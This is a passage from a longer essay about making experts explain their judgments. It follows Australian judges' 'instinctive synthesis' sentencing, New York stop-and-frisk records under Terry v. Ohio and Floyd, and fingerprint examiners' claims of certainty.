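The rule adds paperwork. Lundegård and colleagues cite English research in which administrative work per patient rose by 172 per cent between 2005 and 2019, and their interviewees already spent time writing notes to protect themselves in an audit. If doctors had to explain every departure from every guideline, they would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Hospitals would do better to require reasons only for the few steps where a departure is most likely to hurt someone.

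Comply or explain also makes compliance the easier choice, since only people who depart from the rule have to justify themselves. Tsandila-Kalakou and colleagues describe doctors who sent patients for X-rays "just to be safe" and nurses who took fall precautions for patients who were not at risk. One of the Swedish doctors told of an elderly woman with anaemia who tried to object to a bone marrow biopsy because an earlier one had been terrible. Her hospital doctors did it anyway. It found no cancer, and she had back pain for months afterwards. If the guideline recommended the biopsy, the doctors would not have had to justify it under comply or explain.

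## Australian judges and sentencing by "instinctive synthesis"

When an Australian judge sends somebody to prison, the judge has to give reasons, and an appeal court can read them. The judge describes the crime and the offender and discusses what favours a longer or shorter term, but often announces a single figure without saying how much any factor added or removed. Australian courts call this "instinctive synthesis". *Instinctive synthesis* (Tai, 2021) describes it as deliberately unstructured, meant to give judges as much freedom as possible to fit the sentence to the individual.

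The phrase "instinctive synthesis" comes from R v Williscroft, a 1975 case in Victoria. The court thought it "profitless" to work out what part each consideration played in a sentence. The main alternative is two-stage sentencing, in which the judge first sets a figure for the offence and then adjusts it for other factors, most of them personal to the offender. For example, a judge might set eight years for a robbery, take off two because the robber is 19 and has no record, and then take a quarter off the remaining six for a guilty plea, leaving four and a half years. A judge using instinctive synthesis might mention the same facts but announce only the final figure.

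### Two and a half years or eight

The leading case is the High Court of Australia's *Markarian v The Queen* (2005). Anthony Markarian, a heroin addict, spent about five months driving for a dealer, Vincent Caccamo, who paid him in heroin. He pleaded guilty to knowingly taking part in the supply of 415 grams of the drug, an offence with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and asked the judge to take four other offences into account. He was on parole for an earlier drug offence at the time of the offending.

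In July 2002 the trial judge sentenced him to two and a half years. The judge said the starting point would have been about three and a half years, which a 25 per cent discount for the guilty plea reduced to 30 months. Taking 25 per cent off exactly 42 months would leave 31.5 months, but the difference is small. The judge stated the discount but did not explain the starting point.

The prosecution appealed, and the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal raised the sentence to eight years. Justice Hulme, who wrote the judgment, complained that nothing explained why the starting point was three and a half years and not five, seven or ten. He wondered whether judges in many of the cases he saw had "plucked" their figures "out of the air". He also disliked the method's effect on appeals, because he could only reply that his own instinct produced a different number.

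Hulme therefore set out his steps. He did not give every running total, but Justice McHugh of the High Court later worked most of them out:

| Step | Hulme's adjustment | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The maximum for supplying less than 250 grams | 15 years |
| Markarian's lesser role | Down by about a third | 10 years |
| Guilty plea | Down by a quarter | 7.5 years |
| The other offences | Up by 18 months to two years | 9 to 9.5 years |
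| Attempts at rehabilitation | Down "to a limited extent" | Not stated |
| Sentence | | 8 years |

McHugh could not see how nine years or more had become eight. Hulme had also started from the maximum for a less serious offence than Markarian's, reasoning that Parliament could not have wanted a lower penalty for a larger quantity. The same adjustments from the correct maximum of 20 years would have given 11.5 to 12 years before allowing for rehabilitation. Hulme's steps were easy to follow, but he gave only loose reasons for the starting point and the deduction of a third.

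The sentence looked odd compared with others. Caccamo, who ran the business, had also received eight years, reduced from 15 because he had helped the authorities. Another of his drivers, who had no criminal record and drove less often, received three years of periodic detention. Official statistics listed 22 people sentenced for the same kind of offence in the previous six and a half years, none to more than eight years. Hulme knew the statistics and acknowledged that his sentence was high, but thought a shorter one would be inadequate.

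### The majority's defence

All six High Court judges who heard the case agreed that the eight-year sentence could not stand. In a joint judgment, four of them held that Hulme should not have started at a maximum and subtracted from it. They thought he had wrongly assumed that a case involving more than 250 grams is always worse than one involving less. They pointed out that supplying a small amount of heroin to make an infant an addict is a very serious crime.

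The four judges defended instinctive synthesis mainly because the factors that affect a sentence conflict and overlap. Chief Justice Gleeson, one of the four, had said in an earlier case that an offender's guilty plea, remorse and help to the police often form "a complex of inter-related considerations". A judge who gives each its own number may count the same thing twice or leave part of it out.

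The robbery example shows another problem with arithmetic. If the judge takes off the quarter for the guilty plea before the two years for youth and good record, the sentence is four years instead of four and a half. The judge can't tell from the crime which order is right, so the majority had a good reason to distrust precise-looking steps.

They still thought judges should explain their sentences. "The law strongly favours transparency," they wrote, and victims, the parties, appeal courts and the public all need reasoning they can follow. They worried that the phrase "instinctive synthesis" might suggest a mystery known only to judges. They refused to make the method a universal rule and accepted that arithmetic might sometimes serve transparency better in a simple case, but they thought Markarian's case involved too many considerations for that.

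When sentencing factors overlap, a judge can explain less about the effect of each, but can still explain a good deal. A judge who cannot separate remorse from the guilty plea can give one figure for their combined effect, or say what the sentence would have been without either. The judge can do this without pretending that every factor has a separate, measurable effect.

### McHugh and Kirby on instinct

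McHugh wrote separately to make a stronger case against two-stage sentencing, which he called "junk science". He argued that the first stage is itself a product of instinct. Hulme had criticised the trial judge for an unexplained three and a half years, but his own reduction of a third was just as hard to justify. McHugh also thought the first stage makes no sense for some crimes. No judge, for example, could ignore a mother's personal circumstances when setting a provisional sentence for killing her newborn baby.

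This argument convincingly answers anyone who thinks that two stages make sentencing scientific, but it is a poor reason for leaving the stages out of a judgment. Hulme had written his figures down, which allowed McHugh to show that they were guesses.

McHugh also claimed that the chance of error grows "exponentially" with each number the judge adds or subtracts, but he gave no evidence for this. More steps do create more opportunities for mistakes, but mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. He cited psychological research showing that people are bad at weighing several pieces of evidence and tend to seize on one or two. But a judge who weighs everything at once is prone to the same problem. McHugh conceded that such a judge might unconsciously give a factor too much or too little weight, and said that without fixed sentences or binding guidelines, instinctive synthesis was "the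 best we can do".

He denied that a judge's instinct is merely personal. "The judicial air is thick with trends, statistics, appellate guidance," he wrote, and a judge may have seen dozens of similar cases. He thought that repeated practice "can only hone" the instinct, which seems too confident. The chick sexers' practice was useful because somebody could cut a bird open and prove them wrong. A judge gets helpful feedback of a different kind, learning from appeals and colleagues what other judges would have done.

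Justice Kirby agreed with the other judges that no single sentence is correct and that a sentence cannot be calculated by arithmetic, but he objected to the word "instinctive". He said that only judges have the instincts in question, so the phrase amounted to a claim to "unexplainable and unreviewable power". Other public officials increasingly had to explain how they used their powers, and he saw no reason to treat sentencing differently. He wanted judges to indicate, at least in general terms, how much weight they had given to the most important factors.

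Kirby suspected that much of the dispute was about words. If instinctive synthesis means only that a judge considers everything relevant and then decides, judges have always done that. By 2005, the practical difference between him and the majority was fairly small. The earlier Victorian position was much more extreme, because it treated sentencing in two stages as a mistake in itself. *Sentencing* (2015), a law journal article, notes that most areas of law face some tension between certainty and flexibility.

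### What the court in Young was worried about

That position came from R v Young, which the Victorian appeal court decided in 1990. The trial judge had used two stages to keep the work orderly and help ensure that nothing relevant was left out. The appeal court accepted the aim but rejected the method. It said that judges in Victoria had never worked this way, that several different sentences could be proportionate to the same offence, and that fixing one of them first would "only multiply the possibilities of error".

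Kirby thought the court had another motive. He wrote in *Markarian* that the Victorian judges had "revealingly" noted that a judge who exposed the steps would make it easier to appeal. He added that every appeal judge would have known this, and that many found sentencing appeals painful and unrewarding.

The court's own words give Kirby some support. It said that rigid formulas were likely to produce inadequate sentences or injustice, and "would certainly lead to an increase in appeals against sentence". Appeals would increase if two-stage sentencing caused more mistakes, as the court believed, but also if it only made existing mistakes easier to find. Kirby's charge depends on the second explanation, and the court's wording is consistent with both.

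However, the court listed extra appeals, alongside injustice, as a drawback of explaining more. Some of those appeals would presumably have come from people whose sentences were wrong and who would otherwise never have found out why. Judges can have respectable reasons for wanting fewer appeals, which are slow and hard on everyone involved. But counting exposure to challenge as a drawback is at least weak evidence of strategic opacity.

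McHugh was blunter fifteen years later. He predicted that two-stage reasoning would give lawyers plenty of material to attack, so appeals would be "inevitable, and likely to succeed". He rejected the reply that the method at least lets appeal courts find mistakes, because he thought the method had caused those mistakes. That would be a good answer if judges who show fewer steps also make fewer mistakes, but nobody can check this by reading judgments that omit the steps.

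### How showing the steps helped Markarian

Australian appeal courts do not change a sentence just because they would have chosen another. Under House v The King (1936), they look for either a specific error, such as relying on a wrong principle, getting the facts wrong or ignoring something relevant, or a result so unreasonable or unjust that the judge must have made an error, even if nobody can identify it.

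A judge who sets out every step can therefore be overturned either for an error in the reasoning or because the sentence itself is wrong. If the judge gives a general discussion and a number, an error in the reasoning is much harder to find, and appeals against the sentence itself seldom succeed. The majority in *Markarian* said it would take a "very exceptional case" for the High Court to hold that a sentence passed by a state appeal court was too long in itself. They declined to hold this about Markarian's eight-year sentence, although it was more than three times his original sentence and matched the dealer's.

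Hulme had tried to make sentencing more open to review, but Markarian won because of the specific errors in Hulme's steps. Kirby thought this ironic. If Hulme and his colleagues had merely said that the first sentence was obviously too low and that instinct led them to eight years, Markarian would almost certainly not have got a hearing in the High Court.

So the system gives judges an incentive to write less, whether or not they think of it that way. They can also be overturned on appeal for saying too little, because they have a duty to give reasons. But that duty rarely requires them to explain the exact figure they chose for the sentence.

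### What Victorian judges told Tai

Tai interviewed judges from Victoria's County Court, Supreme Court and Court of Appeal. Most would accept general guidance, such as sentencing principles, but opposed hard limits on their discretion. Many were also willing to overlook problems with the transparency and consistency of instinctive synthesis in order to keep that discretion.

The judges worked in a more structured way than the official theory suggests. They sorted facts under broad headings, such as the objective seriousness of the offence and factors relating to the offender, and the vast majority found this useful for organising many competing considerations. The headings resemble the two stages that the court in Young had rejected, although a judge can use them without attaching a figure to each.

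Tai found that this informal process was broadly similar to the sentencing guidelines used in England and Wales and to a proposal for Victoria. Many of the judges still strongly opposed guidelines. Tai attributes this largely to a mistaken belief that guidelines strictly limit judges' discretion rather than structure it. That is probably true of some judges, but others may understand the difference and expect guidelines to become stricter once appeal courts begin to enforce them.

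The thesis also examines "appeal proofing" and "defensive writing", and whether judges' published remarks accurately reflect how they reached their decisions. Nguyen's worry about experts who invent presentable reasons for the public also applies to proposals for fuller reasons. If a judge chooses the sentence first and then writes whatever is least likely to attract an appeal, the offender will learn little more about the decision from longer reasons.

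Tai's interviews are better evidence of what judges want than of how well they sentence. But they do show that judges can want discretion and still be able to describe their work, because the same judges who defended an unstructured method could describe the structure they used.

### Two rulings from 2026

In New South Wales, a judge who sentences someone for several offences may impose one total, called an aggregate sentence. The judge must also record the sentence each offence would have received on its own. The High Court of Australia's *The King v McGregor* (2026) concerned a man who had pleaded guilty to four federal offences involving child abuse and received an aggregate sentence of 11 years and six months. One of the offences carried a minimum of seven years, which a judge could reduce only for a guilty plea or cooperation.

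For that offence, the trial judge recorded a starting point of eight years and a reduction of 30 per cent. But the judge had calculated the reduction on the seven-year minimum, which gave 25.2 months, instead of on the starting point, which would have given 28.8 months. After rounding, this made the sentence three months too long. The state appeal court corrected the mistake, considered the whole sentence afresh and reduced the total to ten years and nine months. McGregor's lawyers could hardly have found the mistake if the judge had announced only the original total.

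The prosecution then argued in the High Court that judges could not use aggregate sentences for federal offences, or at least not for those with a minimum term. One of its arguments was that a single total "threatens to obscure how the instinctive synthesis was resolved". A majority of the court dismissed the appeal in March 2026. Chief Justice Gageler and two colleagues confirmed that judges still choose the total by instinctive synthesis, but relied on the separate figures, which help to show how a judge reached the total and so make the method easier to check.

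In *Forrest v Commonwealth Director of Public Prosecutions* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether a judge must state the discount for a guilty plea. Rodney Forrest, an investment manager, had photographed confidential plans for a company takeover, bought shares in the target company and made a profit of $309,571.84. The trial judge said that his early guilty pleas would receive "significant weight" but declined to give a percentage. Forrest argued that this left him to guess the size of the discount.

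In May 2026 two of the three appeal judges, Abraham and Vandongen, held that the trial judge had no duty to give a figure for the guilty plea discount. Federal law requires judges to consider a guilty plea, its timing and its benefit to the community, but not to quantify the discount. The same law does require a figure when an offender gets a shorter sentence for promising future cooperation, so Parliament evidently could have required one for guilty pleas too. The third judge, Lee, decided the case on another ground and left the question open.

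Abraham and Vandongen nevertheless thought it desirable for judges to state the discount, and said they would do so when they resentenced Forrest. Five judges in New South Wales, including Chief Justice Bathurst, had taken the same view in 2018. The argument for a number is unusually strong here because the discount is partly an incentive. Even McHugh accepted that courts offer it to encourage early pleas, a purpose separate from deciding how much punishment the crime deserves. People deciding whether to plead guilty need to know roughly what they would gain, and they can learn very little from the phrase "significant weight".

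State laws also cast doubt on the idea that judges cannot separate the effect of a guilty plea from other factors. In Western Australia, judges must set a sentence and then quantify the discount for the plea. In Victoria, they reach a sentence by instinctive synthesis and then must state what it would have been without the plea. Victorian courts have called this artificial, and a judge may well calculate the hypothetical sentence by working backwards from the actual one. The figure still gives defendants more information than a description of the discount in words.

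Forrest won his appeal for another reason. He had falsely told the police that he had no inside information, and the trial judge called this denial an "important measure of the criminality involved". All three appeal judges found this was an error. Lee explained that lying to the police can show a lack of remorse, but the trial judge had treated it as making the original crime more serious. The court reduced the total sentence from six years to five years and three months. Lee was not convinced that six years had been manifestly excessive, so an appeal based only on the sentence's length might have failed. As in the cases of Markarian and McGregor, the court could find the error because the judge had written it down.

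### Review without a right answer

No later event can prove that a four-year sentence was right, whereas a chick sexer's judgment can be checked when the chick grows a comb, and a surgeon's by whether the patient lives. The High Court has long held that punishment has several purposes, including protecting society, deterring crime, retribution and reform, and that these may point to different sentences, so two judges can agree on every fact and still disagree about which purpose matters more.

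Researchers can measure results for some of these purposes, for example by counting how many people commit another crime after release. But nobody can observe what the same person would have done after a shorter sentence. Judges also tend to give longer sentences to people they consider more dangerous, so simply comparing reoffending rates after longer and shorter sentences would mislead, as raw death rates do for surgeons who take different patients. Retribution has no later result to count. Of the experts discussed so far, judges have the best case for saying that outsiders cannot check their work by its outcomes.

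Reviewers therefore compare judges with one another. McHugh thought that experienced judges would usually agree on a range of reasonable sentences, though not on a single figure. *The Jurisprudence of the High Court of Australia on Sentencing* (2023) describes how appeals came to be used this way, to maintain standards and correct the "idiosyncratic views of individual judges". Such comparisons can identify a judge who is far out of line, but not a mistake that most judges share. Testing medical students against a panel of doctors has the same weakness.

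In *Markarian*, two courts sentenced the same man for the same crimes, and one sentence was more than three times as long as the other. A single case cannot show how often judges disagree this widely, especially one that reached the High Court partly because it was unusual. Measuring that would require many judges to sentence the same offenders independently. Even with the full file, the High Court said it was "unable to say" whether the original sentence of two and a half years was correct, and it sent the case back to the state appeal court to decide again.

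If nobody can check a sentence by its results, the judge's reasons matter more, because they are most of what a reviewer can examine. So the judges' best argument against reviewing outcomes also supports reviewing the process more closely. They are right that the process will never yield a formula, but a judge who cannot explain why five years is better than four can usually say which facts would have changed the sentence.

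McHugh's own model of the traditional method was R v Herring, a 1956 case in which Chief Justice Street sentenced a prisoner to five years. Street said he would have given a longer sentence if the man had been older or had a criminal record that counted against leniency. He gave no percentages or starting point, but later lawyers could expect a longer sentence for an older client with a record, and could ask for an explanation if a young first offender received more than five years for a similar crime.

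## Police hunches and the duty to state articulable facts

American police officers have less freedom to withhold their reasons, at least in principle, than Australian judges, who may announce a sentence without explaining the exact figure. An officer who stops someone in the street must be able to name the facts that aroused suspicion, and a hunch is not enough, however experienced the officer. New York's police recorded their reasons for millions of stops, and these records provide unusually good evidence of the effects of a duty to give reasons.

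### What Detective McFadden saw

One afternoon in October 1963, the Cleveland detective Martin McFadden noticed two men, Terry and Chilton, standing on a street corner. He had been a policeman for 39 years and had watched that district for shoplifters and pickpockets for 30. He could not say precisely what first drew his eye. "They didn't look right to me at the time," he testified. He watched from a shop entrance for ten minutes or more as the men took turns walking past the same shop window, looking in, and returning to confer. They made about a dozen trips. McFadden suspected that they were planning a robbery. He followed them, found them talking to a third man, and patted down all three. Terry and Chilton had revolvers, and the third man was unarmed.

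The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and an arrest requires "probable cause" to believe that the person has committed a crime. The Supreme Court upheld the search in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). Chief Justice Warren's opinion allowed officers to stop and frisk people on evidence weaker than probable cause, but only if they could point to "specific and articulable facts" that would satisfy a reasonably cautious person. Judges should give weight to the inferences an officer draws from those facts "in light of his experience", but not to a mere hunch, and an officer's good faith does not make up for missing facts.

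Under this rule, officers may not act against anyone on grounds they cannot state. McFadden's hunch was still useful, because it made him watch. The law allowed him to watch the two men on a hunch, which did them no harm, and required facts only before he laid hands on them. The Swedish doctor used intuition in much the same way when a sense that "something feels off" led to a further search for a cause.

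Warren recognised that courts had only a weak means of enforcing the rule. Judges can exclude evidence that the police found illegally, but this doesn't deter officers who have no interest in a prosecution, and it does nothing for a person whom the police search and release. Because there is nothing to exclude unless the officer found evidence, judges mostly hear about the hunches that turned out to be right, and they might easily conclude that experienced officers are rarely wrong.

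### How experience filled the gap

New York's courts had already deferred more to the police. *All of the Mysticism of Police Expertise* (Segal, 2012) describes how prosecutors and police chiefs campaigned for the state's 1964 stop-and-frisk law and then defended it by presenting officers as trained professionals. In *People v. Peters*, officials argued that policemen acquire a sensitivity to crime much as doctors and lawyers acquire professional instincts. The state's highest court agreed in 1966 that an experienced officer's "intuitive knowledge" should guide judges deciding whether a suspicion was reasonable. When *Terry* reached the Supreme Court, lawyers from the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, warned against the "dangerous mysticism" of police intuition. Segal argues that Warren criticised New York's approach while quietly adopting much of its deference.

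Segal also points out that officers used this power on people whose behaviour they could not interpret, because an officer who understood what was happening could often make an arrest instead. The department's training material acknowledged that white officers had particular difficulty in minority neighbourhoods, and in 1966 only 5 or 6 per cent of the force was black.

The Supreme Court gave experience a larger role in *United States v. Arvizu* (2002). According to the Court's summary, a Border Patrol agent stopped a car on an unpaved road in remote Arizona and found more than 100 pounds of marijuana. The agent had noticed, among other things, that the driver slowed down, that the children in the car waved oddly and that smugglers used the route. An appeals court dismissed several of these facts as innocent. LexPlug's *United States v. Arvizu* explains that the Supreme Court rejected this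 "divide-and-conquer analysis". Innocent facts can add up to reasonable suspicion, and officers may use their training to draw inferences that other people would miss.

Several weak signs can together justify more suspicion than any one of them alone. Suppose one driver in 100 on a road is a smuggler, and three independent signs are each twice as common among smugglers as among other drivers. When a driver shows all three, the odds of smuggling rise eightfold, from 1:99 to 8:99, or about a one in 13 chance. But the calculation fails if the signs are no more common among smugglers, or if they overlap. A driver who slows down, stiffens and avoids looking at the agent may simply be nervous, and an agent who treats these as three signs counts the nervousness three times. The agent is supposed to know from experience how strongly each sign indicates smuggling, but a judge cannot check this without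 knowing how often the same signs led the agent to stop an innocent driver.

Lvovsky (2017), in *The Judicial Presumption of Police Expertise*, shows that such deference extended well beyond street stops. Mid-century courts accepted police as expert witnesses on criminals' habits. They also upheld vaguely worded criminal laws, partly because they trusted trained officers not to apply them arbitrarily. Lvovsky argues that judges came to believe sincerely in police expertise, partly because they so often heard police assert it, both in court and outside, but such repetition is poor evidence that the expertise is real.

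The American Judges Association's *When is Deference to Police Expertise Abdication of Judicial Responsibility?* (2016) reproduces an opinion in which a judge observed that the police force in the case kept no records that might rebut an inference of racial bias. Courts that did not examine the "so-called expertise" might therefore be approving stops based on race.

### How a reason becomes a stock phrase

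From 1964, New York City police officers had to complete a form, the UF-250, whenever they frisked someone or used force to stop them, and supervisors were supposed to discuss the reports with them. Trainers told officers to expect close questioning in court, where a case might depend on how the officer "tells his story". Within two years the number of forms was falling, and the department did not know whether officers were stopping fewer people or ignoring the paperwork.

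An older version of the form had a large blank space for the officer's reasons. In November 2002 the department replaced it with one that was mostly tick boxes, such as "Furtive Movements" and "Suspicious Bulge". In a recording played at a later trial, a supervisor said "Now it's easy" and recalled previously having to write a two-page story for each stop.

That trial was *Floyd v. City of New York*, in which black and Hispanic New Yorkers challenged the way the police used stop and frisk. Judge Scheindlin (2013) found that officers had ticked "Furtive Movements" on 42 per cent of stop forms between 2004 and 2009, and on nearly 60 per cent in 2009. These figures exclude stops prompted by a police radio message. One officer testified that furtive movements could include changing direction, looking over one's shoulder, fidgeting and stuttering. Another mentioned people who sat outside a building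 and then made a quick movement. Scheindlin quoted a 2005 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner complained that the police can describe anyone as suspicious, whether the person stands still or moves, and called such claims "subjective, promiscuous appeals to an ineffable intuition".

The form required a reason for the stop, but nobody checked whether it was a good one. Supervisors made sure officers had filled in the boxes, and the department's auditors accepted forms that gave "Furtive Movements" as the only ground. Officers were also under pressure to make more stops, so it was useful to have a phrase that fit almost any behaviour, satisfied every reviewer and could not be disproved later. In one three-month sample, an officer named Edgar Gonzalez ticked the same four boxes on 99 per cent of his forms. Across the city, officers reported a high-crime area in about 55 per cent of stops, regardless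 of how much crime the area had.

The number of boxes ticked per form rose between 2004 and 2009. The city's experts described a steady improvement in the use of stops, but Scheindlin thought officers might simply have learned to make a stop look justified. Over the same period, the share of forms that named no specific crime rose from 1 to 36 per cent.

Officers were also supposed to write down the details of each stop in a notebook. Every patrol borough failed the department's annual audit of these entries ten years in a row. The officer who stopped a plaintiff named Devin Almonor wrote only the time, that he had stopped two males, and that one had refused something, but the word for what he refused is illegible. Scheindlin found that stop unconstitutional.

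### Counting what officers found

The police recorded 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012. Six per cent ended in an arrest, another 6 per cent in a summons, and the other 88 per cent in no further action. Officers frisked someone in 52 per cent of the stops and found a weapon in 1.5 per cent of those frisks, or one in 67. By comparison, McFadden found two guns on three men.

The plaintiffs' expert, Jeffrey Fagan, also assessed the stops by the reasons officers ticked on the forms. He assumed that the forms were accurate and treated some reasons, such as behaviour that suggested a drug deal, as enough to justify a stop on their own. He classed a stop as apparently unjustified if the officer had ticked only one weaker reason. About 6 per cent of stops, or at least 200,000, failed this test. A stop passed if the officer had ticked only furtive movements and a high-crime area,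 because those counted as two weaker reasons.

A review of the stated reasons found fault with about 6 per cent of stops, although 88 per cent led to neither an arrest nor a summons. A stop that led to neither may still have been reasonable, since if the police stopped only people with a one in five chance of having committed a crime, four out of five would be innocent. But an officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect that a person is armed before frisking them, and it is hard to see how officers could have had such grounds for most frisks if 98.5 per cent found no weapon.

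Because the police recorded both reasons and results, Fagan could also check whether the reasons predicted the results. Stops were 18 per cent more likely to lead to an arrest when the officer had not ticked "Furtive Movements", and 22 per cent more likely when the high-crime box was blank. The two most common reasons therefore did not identify the best-founded stops. This doesn't prove that furtive people are more innocent than others, since officers who left those boxes blank may have had something more solid to report, such as an apparent drug deal.

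An overall hit rate, the share of stops or frisks that find something, can hide large differences between kinds of frisk. Statisticians can measure these differences by grouping past frisks according to what the officer knew beforehand, such as the place, the time and the suspected crime, and calculating how often each group produced a weapon. Suppose that 10,000 frisks follow a witness's report and 10 per cent find a weapon, while 90,000 follow a furtive movement and 0.5 per cent do. The overall rate is 1.45 per cent, close to New York's. If the police stopped making the second kind of frisk, they would make 90 per cent fewer frisks and still find 1,000 of the 1,450 weapons. A written rule could make this selection without any officer's intuition, though only a trial on new cases would show how well it worked.

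The results also differed by race:

| | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of residents, 2010 | 23% | 29% | 33% |
| Share of stops | 52% | 31% | 10% |
| Stops that found a weapon | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Stops that found other contraband | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.3% |

The lower hit rates suggest that officers needed less evidence to stop black and Hispanic people. Averages alone can't prove this, because a few very obvious cases among white suspects could raise the hit rate for white people. But Fagan also found that, other things being equal, the odds of an arrest or summons were 8 per cent lower when the person stopped was black.

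Adjusting stop statistics for the reasons officers give can conceal bias. Officers ticked "Furtive Movements" on the stop form in 48 per cent of stops of black people and 40 per cent of stops of white people between 2010 and mid-2012, and Scheindlin saw no evidence that black people moved more furtively. If a statistician treats the tick as a fact about the suspect, part of the officer's bias will be counted as a legitimate reason for the stop. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that estimates which adjust for everything on the form may understate the unjustified burden on minorities. It proposes adjusting for risk instead, as New York's health department does when it assesses surgeons.

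### What the records leave out

Officers did not complete a form for every stop, and nobody knows how many are missing. If they were more likely to skip the paperwork when they found nothing, the true hit rate was lower than the recorded one. Some recorded hits were also weak evidence that the original suspicion was correct. An officer might stop someone for one crime and arrest them on an old warrant, or issue a summons that a court later dismissed.

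The records don't cover armed people whom the police never stopped, so they can't show how many weapons officers missed. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) notes that the people in the data also differ systematically from the city's population, partly because the police patrolled some places more than others.

The city objected that a hit rate misses crimes that a stop prevents. A man casing a building may go home after an officer questions him, and the stop will count as a failure. This must happen sometimes, but the city did not identify a single lawful stop that had prevented a crime without also giving grounds for an arrest. Scheindlin thought it highly implausible that such cases could explain much of the 88 per cent.

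Deterrence is harder to assess. Mayor Michael Bloomberg argued that people would carry more guns if the police stopped looking for them. If he was right, a low hit rate might mean that the policy was working. But a high hit rate would presumably have counted as success too, so no hit rate could have counted against the policy. The Bristol surgeons interpreted their death rates similarly. Testing the claim would require comparing gun crime in similar areas with more and fewer stops. Even good evidence of deterrence would not give an officer a reason to suspect a particular passer-by, which *Terry* requires.

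Recorded stops rose to 686,000 in 2011 and later became much rarer. *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* (2024) uses data on 34,009 stops from 2018 to 2020, 62 per cent of them prompted by emergency calls. In the *Floyd* data, officers initiated 78 per cent of stops themselves. The researchers processed their data first, so the totals are not strictly comparable, but stops based on an officer's own suspicion seem to have fallen especially sharply.

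### The best case for hunches

McFadden noticed something real before he could say what it was, as other officers presumably do. In a 1967 case quoted in Alexi's *What is the role of police officers*, a California court called the ability to notice suspicious conduct an acquired skill that protects the public, and said its benefits "should not be lost because the cold record" of a case is incomplete. Scheindlin acknowledged that officers also have to decide quickly and sometimes in danger.

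A duty to give reasons may serve such officers badly. An officer who reacts to a real cue but can't name it still has to tick a box on the form, and "Furtive Movements" is the obvious choice. An officer who needs one more stop to satisfy a supervisor can tick the same box, and so can one who is reacting to skin colour, perhaps without realising it. All three stops then look alike on the form, which supports Nguyen's worry about invented reasons.

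This argument gives good reason to distrust officers' stated reasons, but it does not show that their hunches deserve trust. Officers could report more honestly if the form had a box marked "hunch". The department could then check those hunches against results, as can be done with doctors' hunches, by counting how often each officer's hunches led to a weapon. An officer who found a weapon in one of every five frisks would have strong evidence of skill. New York's overall figures can't rule out that a few such officers existed.

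*Terry* would still forbid a frisk based only on a hunch, even by that officer. Police may miss some weapons as a result, but the rule has a justification beyond accuracy. A hatchery that trusts a poor chick sexer suffers from the mistakes itself, whereas a police officer's mistakes harm innocent pedestrians. A pedestrian can dispute a claim that he looked into the same window a dozen times, perhaps with a witness or a camera, but he has no way to dispute an officer's feeling.

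### Reasons with and without results

When nobody counts the results, a duty to give reasons mainly helps the few people whose cases get a full hearing. Twelve people testified in *Floyd* about nineteen stops. Scheindlin found that nine of the stops were unconstitutional and that five others were lawful but included an unlawful frisk. She could make these findings only because officers had to justify what they did, and even then it took weeks of testimony. She estimated that trying all 4.4 million stops would take many judges several lifetimes, and for everyone else who was stopped, the duty produced only a form with a ticked box.

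A police department can compare the reasons officers give with what they find across many stops. If frisks based on "Furtive Movements" rarely turn up a weapon, the department can require officers to describe the movement or stop accepting the phrase as a ground for a frisk. It can also identify an officer who gives the same reasons for every stop and almost never finds anything.

Good results cannot substitute for a police officer's reasons as they can for a hatchery worker's. Scheindlin refused to consider whether stop and frisk reduced crime, because a policy can be effective and still violate people's rights. A frisk that finds a gun is unlawful if the officer chose the person only because of his race, and finding the gun does not show why the officer chose him. Scheindlin therefore ordered an independent monitor and a trial of body-worn cameras, which would give reviewers evidence beyond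 the officer's own account. According to the ABA Journal, the police unions objected that the monitor and other remedies would make it harder for officers to do their jobs.

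## Fingerprint examiners and the claim of training and experience

Police officers must be able to state the facts behind a frisk, but courts have long let fingerprint examiners rest their conclusions on training and experience. American courts have routinely admitted examiners' testimony since 1911, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for federal judges. Nobody measured examiners' accuracy on a large scale until a century later.

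### How an examiner compares two prints

A print from a crime scene, called a latent print, is often small, smudged or distorted. The examiner compares it with an exemplar, a clearer print taken from a known person with ink or a scanner. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the usual method. The examiner first studies the latent print alone, so that the clearer one does not suggest features that aren't there. The examiner then compares the two prints side by side, looking at the overall pattern, the points where a ridge ends or splits in two, and sometimes tiny details such as pores. The examiner concludes that the same finger made both prints, that different fingers did, or that the comparison is inconclusive. A second examiner checks any match.

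Much of a fingerprint comparison is easy to put into words. An examiner can mark ten points on a photograph and a layperson can see whether they line up. But pressure and dirt can make two prints of the same finger look different, so the examiner has to judge whether each difference is a distortion or a sign of another finger. The examiner also has to decide how much agreement is enough. In a 2002 survey, European countries that counted points required between 8 and 16, but the FBI had no minimum. The fingerprint specialist David Ashbaugh wrote that agreement is enough when, in the examiner's opinion, the details are unique enough to rule out everyone else in the world.

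Each fingerprint examiner applies a personal threshold for declaring a match. Hicklin, Ulery and colleagues (2020) attribute differences between examiners partly to these "implicit individual decision thresholds". One examiner may declare a match where another would call the comparison inconclusive, and no written standard settles which of them is right.

Examiners had good reasons for refusing to set a fixed minimum number of matching features. No study had justified any particular minimum, and a count doesn't reflect how clear or rare each feature is. But these are reasons to develop a better measure, and nobody had good data on how rare the features were either.

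### Claims of certainty

In a television interview broadcast in 2003, a reporter asked Stephen Meagher, who headed an FBI fingerprint unit, whether an expert would ever tell a court that a match was 80 or 90 per cent certain. He said no, adding that examiners testified with "100-percent certainty". The profession's guidelines treated a "probable" or "likely" match as outside the limits of the science. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* notes that some people claimed a "zero error rate" for the method if an experienced examiner applied it properly. That condition let the method's defenders blame any mistake on the examiner, so no mistake could count against the method.

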